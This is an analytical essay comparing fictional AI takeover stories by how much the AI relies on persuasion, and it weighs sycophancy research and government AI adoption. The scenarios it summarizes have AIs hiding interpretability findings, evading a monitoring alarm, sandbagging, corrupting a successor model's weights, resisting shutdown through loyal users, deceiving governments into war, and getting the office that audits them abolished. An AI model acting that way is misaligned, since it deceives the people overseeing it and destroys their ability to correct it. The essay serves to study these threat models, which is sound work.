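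America responds by threatening any government that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also makes a counter-offer. Countries that agree to inspections of their data centres can share 15% of America's AI computing power and use a strong version of Elara-3, and the closest allies get limited votes on important decisions. All of those allies accept, as do various other countries. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

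Agent-4 then makes itself more necessary. It helps criminals and terrorist organisations, and some governments give it a role in law enforcement, where it helps reduce the crime. With Deep-2, the improved version of its Chinese ally, it runs tens of thousands of disguised online accounts that stir up hostility towards America. As war starts to look likely, many countries put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and missiles. It hacks the military software of those that don't. It also works with a few terrorist groups to produce viruses.

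Even after all this, the two AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight one another. An Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, so the world war the AIs wanted doesn't happen. They make a deal with Elara-3 instead. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and America and its allies the remaining quarter, while the two misaligned AIs leave Earth alone. A new AI will enforce both this deal and an arms control treaty, which most of the world believes is the whole agreement.

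Persuasion matters most in this story. Agent-4 could have hacked some military systems from its mining farms, but it needs willing governments for computing power, access and the fear it hopes to turn into a war. Persuasion also meets the most resistance here. Someone makes the opposing case with money behind it, and many of the leaders Agent-4 wanted end up with America. This AI is better at manipulating people than the one in *AI 2027* but gets less from them, largely because it has competition.

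Kokotajlo says the whole sequence feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and that the AIs would then have attempted a takeover after all. Veld chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out.

### People as hired hands

In the earliest of the recent stories, Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (February 2025), an AI called U3 considers waiting for heads of state to put it into their armies and for chief executives to build the economy around it. It rejects this approach because its rivals are growing stronger every day, and chooses a faster and more violent method. Like an AI in a fast takeoff, U3 has little time, although here the pressure comes from other AIs.

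Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story a worst nightmare, not a prediction. Partway through, Clymer admits to being 22 and having done no serious biology since high school, and says the guesses are probably "wildly off".

U3 takes over its own company by hacking. It plants malware in code that the engineers copy between machines, and from then on it decides what they see. When safety researchers find a promising way to read its thoughts, U3 makes the results look worthless. It hands a compressed copy of itself to an Israeli spy inside the company, and within months it is running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres. Another copy gets onto the open internet and earns money from remote jobs, trading and scams.

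U3 uses that money to found several biotechnology companies with real boards and employees. A chief executive who appears only on video calls arouses no suspicion. Young laboratory workers wear headsets that film everything they see, and U3 gives them instructions through earbuds. They think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are making mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. No person or animal has any immunity to these organisms, and one of them, a mould, is U3's main weapon.

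These workers do the job of the accomplice in Yudkowsky's protein plot, on a larger scale and over several months. U3 deceives them about the purpose of the work, but otherwise they are doing ordinary paid work for their employer. Clymer writes that many ordinary companies also direct their workers through AI by this time, so nobody finds the arrangement odd.

Before it releases the mould, U3 carries out a more ambitious deception. It could probably defeat the world's armies, but it wants them to damage each other first. It sends an assistant in the Chinese leadership's offices a fake request for a memo on invading Taiwan, with instructions on where to leave it. A CIA informant finds it there. U3 supplies more false evidence, some of it through Chinese aides it is blackmailing, and the CIA becomes confident that China will invade in three months. Meanwhile, U3 tells China's leaders that America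 is planning to attack their AI supply chains.

U3 finally calls an American warship in the voice of a senior commander and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The officer who takes the call checks the authentication codes, and they match. Persuasion and hacking are almost impossible to separate here, because the voice is a deception but the officer obeys it because U3 has broken into the military's communications. The strike surprises the American president, who then decides to make use of it and asks Congress to authorise a war. Within two weeks both countries have used up most of their long-range missiles.

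Then the diseases appear in 30 major cities. U3 has already vaccinated some criminal groups and cult leaders or mailed them protective suits, and it now offers to save them if they join it. They come to its hidden bases and make radios, cameras, vaccines and more suits. U3 watches them constantly, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears by the next morning. It also offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, while America and China ignore the offer and bombard U3's bases. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive.

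U3 influences many people, including two governments, but it rarely has to keep anyone's trust. The war improves its odds, though it isn't necessary. The recruits matter more, because U3 needs human workers until it has enough robots. But people who will die without its vaccine need little persuading, so their recruitment is mostly coercion. Persuasion matters more here than in Branwen's story of Clippy, but less than the number of deceived people suggests.

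In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a company called Galvanic owns an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion document to a video retelling, quotes many of the book's details. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours, working on mathematical problems. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers rather than words. As it thinks, it develops something like a new language, and an alarm that Galvanic has tested on earlier AIs fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because the proof would attract attention. It solves a few other problems in a way that will make the next day's training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

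Companies often produce a smaller, cheaper version of a successful model, and Galvanic plans one called Sable-mini. To control Sable-mini too, copies of Sable then break into Galvanic and replace the model's final weights with ones Sable has chosen. Sable gains influence among its public users and pays other people to work for it. It also experiments with narrow versions of itself that are cleverer in one subject but have lost the ability to disobey. One specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and molecular machines arrive only near the end.

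Yudkowsky also wrote the protein plot, so the book allows an unusually direct comparison. The AI in that plot needed one helper for a few days, while Sable has many users and helpers, works with them for much longer, and gets its molecular machines last. The larger role for people is partly a storytelling choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible plot. Medium weight is a reasonable estimate for persuasion in this story, because Sable's paid helpers are still closer to suppliers than to followers, and it gains control of its own successor by hacking.

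*I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a story from the autumn of 2026, returns almost entirely to control by machine. A teenager called Seth picks up a phone, and an AI greets him by name and explains that it controls every device connected to the internet and is now responsible for the planet. It can instantly make any person unconscious. It admits that this is a threat, and says it would rather Seth heard an honest account from it than a worse one from somebody else.

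The AI will still need "human hands" for several months, and it offers high wages for the work, with no penalty for refusing. Its politeness may well make life easier for everybody, but it already has control by then, whether or not Seth agrees. The forum files the story under fiction, so it fits the definition of a takeover story less neatly than the others.

One story doesn't show that the fashion has changed again, but AI hacking had become much less speculative by the time joec wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a summer when AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and attacked other companies. It mentions persuasion too, in a similar incident at Anthropic where agents manipulated people.

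### Old and new stories side by side

The weights below are judgements, and they leave out the AI's early pretence of being harmless.

| Story | Whom the AI persuades, deceives or recruits | Other routes | Weight of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's protein plot (2008) | One person, for a few days | Protein design, then molecular nanotechnology | Very low |
| Bostrom's four phases (2014) | Its keepers or one accomplice, usually with an alternative | Hacking, nanotechnology | Low |
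| Branwen's Clippy (2022) | Some sales staff, then millions of internet users for days | Hacking, tiny machines | Low |
| Clymer's U3 (2025) | Laboratory staff, two governments, cults and criminals | Hacking, mirror life, war | Low to medium |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | A committee, then most senior US officials, for over two years | Robots, engineered disease | High |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable (2025) | Public users and paid helpers | Hacking, a pathogen, late molecular machines | Medium |
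| Kastner's chief executive (2025) | A committee, the government and the public | Secretly loyal AIs, flaws in military software | High |
| Veld's Agent-4 (2026) | Leaders of several dozen countries, and online audiences | Hacking, drones, viruses | High, but ends in a deal |
| joec's AI (2026) | Paid workers, once it has control | Command of every connected device | Low |

The newer stories give persuasion more weight on average, but all three "high" ratings go to scenarios from one organisation, the AI Futures Project. The other three stories range from low to medium, and the most recent of them resembles the older plots. Much of the apparent change in the genre may therefore reflect one group's view of how a takeover would go, which the success of *AI 2027* made prominent.

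These writers did not work independently either. Kastner and Veld both wrote their scenarios with the AI Futures Project while on the same research training programme, and Kastner helped develop the idea for Veld's. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired the story of U3. U3 still relies heavily on disease and hacking, so writers who talk to one another can disagree about how an AI would best take over the world.

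These nine stories are a small, hand-picked sample, most of them chosen because they are well known, and can't represent everything that people have written about AI takeover. All the recent ones date from February 2025 or later, so they cannot show whether the move towards persuasion had begun in 2024. The gap between old and new would also be smaller if the older group included Sotala's company adviser, from 2018, and Karnofsky's recruiting AIs, from 2022.

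## The view that stories followed the example of chat assistants

When Yudkowsky published the protein plot, no AI could hold a useful conversation. Writers imagining a dangerous one had to start from theory, or from the calculating machines behind Bostrom's clever nerd. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few years the AI most people knew chatted, gave advice and was nice to them. According to the first account, writers took this familiar AI, made it misaligned and far more capable, and let it win by doing more of what it already did.

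### Finding someone to talk to

The AIs in the older plots had to find a way to contact people, as when Clippy invents employees so that it can talk to sales staff. A chat assistant is already talking to people when the story begins, because its developers built it to do so. Writers in early 2025 had the example of ChatGPT, which had about 400 million weekly users that February, according to OpenAI. Its weekly users rose from 900 million in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, on the Chinese news site DoNews.

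These users start the conversations themselves and bring private matters to them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. An AI that needed an accomplice could choose among people who had already told it about their debts, grudges and loneliness.

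Chat assistants appear in the recent stories. In *AI 2027*, a cheap model goes on sale to the public in July 2027, and 10% of Americans, most of them young, come to consider an AI a close friend. Officials later talk to Agent-5 through an ordinary chatbot interface with video added. Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project opens with Elara-1, an AI that proves to be an extremely reliable personal assistant.

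But the plots make little use of all those users. Yudkowsky's AI needed only one gullible person, who was easy to find. A billion users would make recruitment easier, but the takeover wouldn't depend on them. In *AI 2027*, the most important persuasion happens among a committee and some senior officials, while access to Agent-5 is expensive and restricted. The public gets Agent-5 in 2028, after people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. Even friendships with AIs don't make the company popular. That July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. In Veld's story, the friendly assistant's successor is the aligned AI, while Agent-4 has lost its users and has to write to foreign governments instead. Kastner's story makes the most of wide use, since ambitious people everywhere let Agent-5 write their speeches, but by then the chief executive is already winning.

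### How training on approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a better argument for this view, because it suggests that ordinary training already pushes AIs towards pleasing people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which their system scores the model's answers to prompts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

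The score doesn't record why somebody liked an answer. If people give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training makes agreement more likely, even if nobody wanted that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as a model that exploits quirks in the people who judge it to look better without being better.

The weight developers give each signal can determine whether training favours honesty or flattery. Suppose a user shows an AI a poor business plan. An honest reply would score 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering reply would score 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and popularity for 20%, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If the developers raise popularity's share to half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.5 to 6, and training begins to favour flattery.

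OpenAI thinks it made a mistake of this kind in April 2025. On the 25th it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

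OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage of its checks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company released it. The problem was obvious by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

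Chat models often side with their users, and the withdrawn update was an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models more than 11,500 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

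One user in the test had pretended to be unemployed for two years in front of a girlfriend. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the AI replied that this behaviour, though unconventional, seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The models rarely said outright that the user was right. They tended to use neutral, academic language, which may be why participants in the later experiments rated flattering and critical AIs as equally objective.

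Those experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI that the researchers had set up either to endorse their behaviour or not to.

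| Experiment | Rise in belief that they were right | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether people thought an AI or a human wrote it | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% | 10% |

Both columns compare people who got approval with people who didn't. The effects are smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but they are still substantial for one short conversation. Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in the two experiments that compared only AI replies, those who got approval were 13% more likely to say they would return. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

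A company that trains its AI on users' approval can therefore end up with a product that makes people more stubborn and that they like better because of it. A writer who had read about this might easily imagine a superintelligence that gains power by pleasing people. But these experiments didn't include a group that received a neutral reply or a group that received no reply, so some of the difference may come from the critical AI persuading people to abandon their first opinion, rather than from the flattering AI making them more stubborn.

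### Users who wanted a model back

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, even though some users enjoyed it. The company met much more resistance in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned online to get the older model back, and some wrote about it as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored version didn't include the April update, so extreme flattery can't be the whole reason for users' attachment.

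The most striking evidence for the chat-assistant view is that users pressed OpenAI to switch GPT-4o back on, without the model having to plan anything. In most takeover stories, somebody tries to switch the AI off. If a misaligned AI had devoted users in a parliament or a defence ministry, they might protect it as GPT-4o's users did, sincerely and without being asked.

However, the users won back only a menu option, which OpenAI could remove again, and the company had a commercial reason to please its subscribers. The New York Times had reported in June on users whose conversations with ChatGPT fed their delusions, but that is a different worry from an AI that seeks power. A government told that an AI was plotting against it would presumably be less accommodating than a firm facing cancelled subscriptions, though the officials in *AI 2027* are no less accommodating.

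### Whether the dates fit

The episodes of 2025 came too late to explain the earliest of the recent stories. Clymer published the story of U3 in February, and *AI 2027* came out on 3 April, three weeks before the sycophantic update. In *AI 2027*, officials feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing a best friend. That line appeared four months before anybody campaigned for GPT-4o, so it looks more like a successful forecast than a response to the news.

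The later stories give this view little support either. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, so they must have finished it before the August campaign. Kastner and Veld published after both episodes, but they borrowed their setting and main AIs from *AI 2027*, where persuasion already had a large part. Of the stories in the comparison, only joec's came after all these events and doesn't borrow that setting, and persuasion has a low weight in it.

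Earlier research on sycophancy could still have influenced the writers, and one story cites some of it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter its users, and if it knows somebody's politics, it agrees with them. A note beside that passage links to research by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, who had tested whether models adopt users' opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) ran one of those older tests on a much newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, which still agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without any instruction to be agreeable.

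Kokotajlo and colleagues clearly knew about sycophancy, but they use it much more to explain why the AI in their story is misaligned than to explain how it wins. In the story, flattery is a symptom of training that rewards answers for looking honest, whether or not they are. The same weakness later leaves Agent-4 with goals its developers didn't intend. Agent-5 then wins over the committee mainly through inside knowledge.

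ChatGPT came out more than two years before the first of these stories, so it could have influenced them. This is only weak evidence that it did, because many other possible influences also came before the stories. ChatGPT also can't explain the persuasion in takeover writing that predates it, such as Karnofsky's description of AIs that recruit people.

### Flattery is different from persuasion

The chat-assistant view also tends to treat flattery and persuasion as one skill. An AI could be very good at flattery but very bad at persuasion. Flattering people means finding out what they think and agreeing with it, which takes hardly any skill once you know their opinions, while persuading them means getting them to think or do something else.

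Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, separated the two. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of it to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or nobody, before making their final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their first leanings on average. The gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among those who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

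The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, but its users ended up about as far apart as people who had talked to nobody, so the extra flattery had cancelled out the persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot changed people's choices, despite its flattery, because it gave them information they had overlooked. Accuracy improved a little in tasks with a right answer, which fits that explanation. Users also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so more flattery doesn't always please people.

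Naveed and Fain also found no sign that flattery changes minds. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth had no special instructions. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it is weaker evidence than the larger study.

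Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate test on factual questions, it answered 82% correctly when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, compared with 9% for the strongly agreeable version. An AI that gives up its answer whenever somebody objects would be bad at organizing a takeover, because it would have to persuade many people to work toward the same goal, including some who don't want to. It would tell a general that the attack was a good idea, then tell a worried safety researcher that the worry was justified.

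Flattery may still make later persuasion easier. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an approving AI 6–9% more in the live chat and the first of the imagined disputes. An AI could spend months earning that trust and then use it to recommend something its user would otherwise have refused, which is close to what Agent-5 does when it slants its advice. But none of these experiments tested this strategy, because the AI never flattered people first and then argued against them. The chat-assistant view requires that trust gained by agreement survive the first serious disagreement, and it is not yet known whether it does.

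Flattery is also enough when people already want what the AI wants. The committee in *AI 2027* hopes to hear that its AI is safe and that America can beat China. When China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning. Agent-5 only has to keep giving them reasons to do what they were already inclined to do. Research on sycophancy makes these scenes more believable, which matters because they lead up to the point where people lose control. It offers less support to Veld's plot, in which dozens of governments have to be persuaded to host an AI that America has condemned.

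### The reasons writers give

These writers have given reasons for their plots, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's wish for a slow and comprehensible one, but they haven't mentioned chatbots as an influence. This is only weak evidence against this view, because writers may not notice every influence, and few people would explain a serious forecast by citing their own use of ChatGPT.

Some writers could have included chat assistants without deciding to, because they started from the AI industry of 2025, which already had chatbots. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by working forward from the present. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that presents Clymer's story, describes the story as grounded in current industry trends.

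The stories also start with AIs that write software. Agent-1's great strength is AI research, and the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. A writer extrapolating from the AI of early 2025 could have imagined mainly a talker or mainly a programmer. Clymer, who started from nearly the same present as Kokotajlo and colleagues, emphasized programming more. Familiarity with chat assistants made a persuasive AI easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain why one writer chose it and another didn't.

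This view also doesn't fit the people the AI persuades. In the plots that give persuasion most weight, the AI mainly tries to persuade committee members, military commanders and heads of government, most of whom are at work when they talk to it. If writers had simply imagined a more powerful version of the chatbot they used at home, we would expect its victims to resemble that chatbot's users, such as lonely people, teenagers and people asking for relationship advice. Such people are in the background of *AI 2027*, but the takeover doesn't depend on them.

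## The view that stories followed AI into offices and government

According to a second account of the newer plots, persuasion has a larger role in them because the AI already works inside organisations. In older plots, a hidden AI had to break out before it could affect much, whereas in the newer ones organisations buy the AI, install it and consult it. Its easiest route to power is therefore through the advice they ask it for. In *AI 2027*, for example, senior officials talk to Agent-5 because it helps them do their jobs.

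In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano described the catastrophe he considered most likely. It begins when AI systems are already in very wide use and many of them fail at about the same time. Such systems don't need to escape, because people have already given them work in important places.

Escaping could even leave an installed AI worse off. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 keeps escape as a last resort because after escaping it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. Bad advice is also harder to recognise than a break-in. If a minister asked which of three firms should supply the army's software, the AI could recommend the one whose product it could most easily control. If anyone objected later, the recommendation would look like an ordinary mistake.

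This worry appeared in print before any of the recent stories. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warned that people who treat these models as assistants and colleagues might come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. It credited the idea to a 2023 paper by Burtell and Woodside.

### Why the AI needs people for longer

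Yudkowsky's AI needs people for only about a week, which is less time than most writers would now assume. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, early discussions considered whether AI could take off literally overnight, but few people today find that plausible, partly because experiments take time to run.

An AI that could outwit people would still depend on them until its machines could do without them, and how long that takes is a separate question from how fast the AI gets smarter. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, named this later milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), defining it as the point when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She puts the chance of reaching it within ten years at about 50%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee),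 the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of reaching it within 20 years at less than 10% and gives a median of 50 years. If an AI able to outmanoeuvre governments arrived in three years, it would need people for roughly another seven years on Cotra's forecast and another 47 on Lee's.

During that time it needs workers. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Six years before the debate, Lee watched small robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well then, but they still aren't everywhere. Until robots improve, an AI could direct people who wear cameras and earpieces, much as U3 does in Clymer's story. Cotra thinks a few thousand of these people might be enough to fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks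 it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered and somebody has to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile that supplies the metal for a part.

The AI would also need what experienced workers know but have never written down. Lee suspects that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

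Permits slow things down too. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* gives the example of an AI that produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast. Patients wouldn't get ten times as many drugs, because the regulator would still take just as long to approve each one. An AI could run a small laboratory without permission, but it could hardly build a power station without it. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* remove most of this delay, and only governments can create them.

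The zones eventually make a million robots a month. If each robot costs $20,000, which is only an assumption, a month's output costs $20 billion. The several hundred million dollars that Branwen's Clippy steals would pay for about a day of production. To raise this much, an AI has to go to investors or a national treasury, and both will want to know what the money is for.

Finally, the AI needs soldiers to support it, or at least to leave it alone. Data centres and power stations are large buildings in known places, and an army can destroy them. Until an AI commands forces of its own, its survival depends on officers choosing not to attack.

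An AI that depends on people doesn't always have to persuade them. It can attract workers with wages, as in *AI 2027*, and investors with profits. But a government can't openly sell exemptions from its laws or command of its army, so an AI that wants these has to persuade officials, unless it bribes or threatens them. The argument from a slower takeoff is therefore much stronger when the AI needs permits or soldiers than when it needs workers.

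Veld's scenario looks like a counterexample because it relies heavily on persuasion even though only about three months pass between Agent-4's appearance and the deal. AI Futures Project says the plot depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it starts, and still considers a fast takeoff highly plausible. But in the scenario, AIs start thinking faster well before factories start building faster. The special chips the treaty requires take nearly a year to make. Agent-4 can outthink every government it writes to, but it still needs their computers, so it has to win them over in weeks.

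The argument would be weaker if AIs had a technical shortcut to doing without human labour. Cotra thinks tiny self-copying machines might free AIs from that dependence before humanoid robots do. A writer who expects this has little reason to abandon the older kind of plot.

### AI in government in 2025 and 2026

Governments have brought AI into their offices quickly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, agreed with OpenAI that each federal agency could use ChatGPT for a year for $1. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and also gave contracts to Google and Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

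The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. A pop-up on staff screens read "I want YOU to use AI", and some staff had never heard of the project. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes its first six months. By the end of August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. The newest figure is from September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

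A person familiar with how the military uses OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracts. Somebody who has an AI tidy up a supply list hasn't deferred to it on anything important, but other routine documents can matter. Hale (2026) found in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that Pentagon officials also use the platform to write reports to Congress. Congress relies on such reports to supervise the military, so an AI that drafts them already has a small influence on what Congress learns.

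President Donald Trump has reportedly sought advice from AI too. In October 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to him about press accounts that he had spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk the previous December. According to these accounts, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if America captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated, and Trump reportedly came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious".

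Democrats demanded that the White House keep its chatbot records after an article in TIME (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). There is no evidence that Grok's answer decided the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The question was not hard, since plenty of human advisers would have given the same answer. If the accounts are right, though, one fairly easy prediction was enough to impress a president, and a few more like it might earn a good deal of trust.

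Other governments are more cautious, at least in public. Irish civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from parliament or the media, according to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. In November 2026 the British government admitted that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, but said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. Officials still seem embarrassed to rely openly on an AI, unlike those in *AI 2027*. But a month earlier, Britain's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*.

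Some officials have already made serious mistakes by trusting AI. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats describe an intelligence report alleging that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. In Britain, an AI made up an earlier visit by an Israeli football team, and police who banned the team's fans from a match cited that visit. People believed the AI because they were used to it being right or because checking was too much trouble, and nobody suggests that either system was trying to persuade them.

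Most of this happened too late to have inspired *AI 2027*, which came out eight months before GenAI.mil opened. Kokotajlo and colleagues must have expected governments to adopt AI, as others did at the time, and the early evidence supports that expectation. The adoption account explains whom the AI persuades in these plots better than the chat-assistant account does, because writers who expect AI to be used throughout government will naturally include officials in their scenes.

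### A minister and fifty good recommendations

It is less clear that an AI in a ministry wins by persuasion. Much of the dispute took place in the comments on an early 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, written by someone who had run tabletop exercises designed by the team behind *AI 2027*.

In the post's scenario, the reader is a busy politician whose AI wants them to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI tells them so in its usual helpful tone. Their chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is hardly ever at work. An AI has fabricated a think tank report showing that the adviser's foreign policy ideas keep failing. Constituents, some of them invented, send angry emails about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI supplies the weakest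 arguments it can find. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

According to the post, a politician will usually have good reason to believe the AI, so it is a mistake to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch. The post also argues that colleagues who insist on checking everything will work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. It doesn't claim that an AI could convince anybody that 1 + 1 = 3, and its argument doesn't depend on that.

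One commenter was unconvinced, arguing that human technical advisers also often have their own aims and exaggerate the threats their field deals with. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, the commenter said, and democracies have survived it. The commenter expected AI to be much worse only if it became superhuman at persuading people or making decisions. The post's author replied that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, because it would earn trust by being useful and would control much of what people read. The commenter answered that this was really a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", and that calling it persuasion was odd.

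Suppose a minister has accepted 50 recommendations from an AI, and all of them turned out well. The AI next recommends merging the small office that audits it into the department that uses it. The minister agrees, and the country loses its best chance of catching the AI.

If competence explains the minister's decision, the minister agreed for the same reason as the previous 50 times. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n successes and no failures as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 good recommendations, that is 51/52, or about 98%. An AI with this record doesn't need to be eloquent and could simply send the minister a list. But this danger arises only when AIs give better advice than the minister's own staff.

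The 98% is misleading because the rule treats the next recommendation as if it were like the others, whereas a misaligned AI can choose when to break the pattern. Suppose the minister initially thought there was a 10% chance that the AI was disloyal. The 50 good recommendations are good evidence that the AI is capable, but a disloyal AI that was waiting for an important decision would have given the same ones as a loyal AI, so the minister should still think there is a 10% chance that it is disloyal.

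If persuasion explains the minister's decision, that decision depended on how the AI made its case. The AI chose evidence the minister would find convincing, left out the auditors' best arguments and perhaps suggested that they were protecting their jobs. An AI with ordinary judgement might manage this if it understood people well enough, so the danger could arrive sooner than if it required exceptional judgement.

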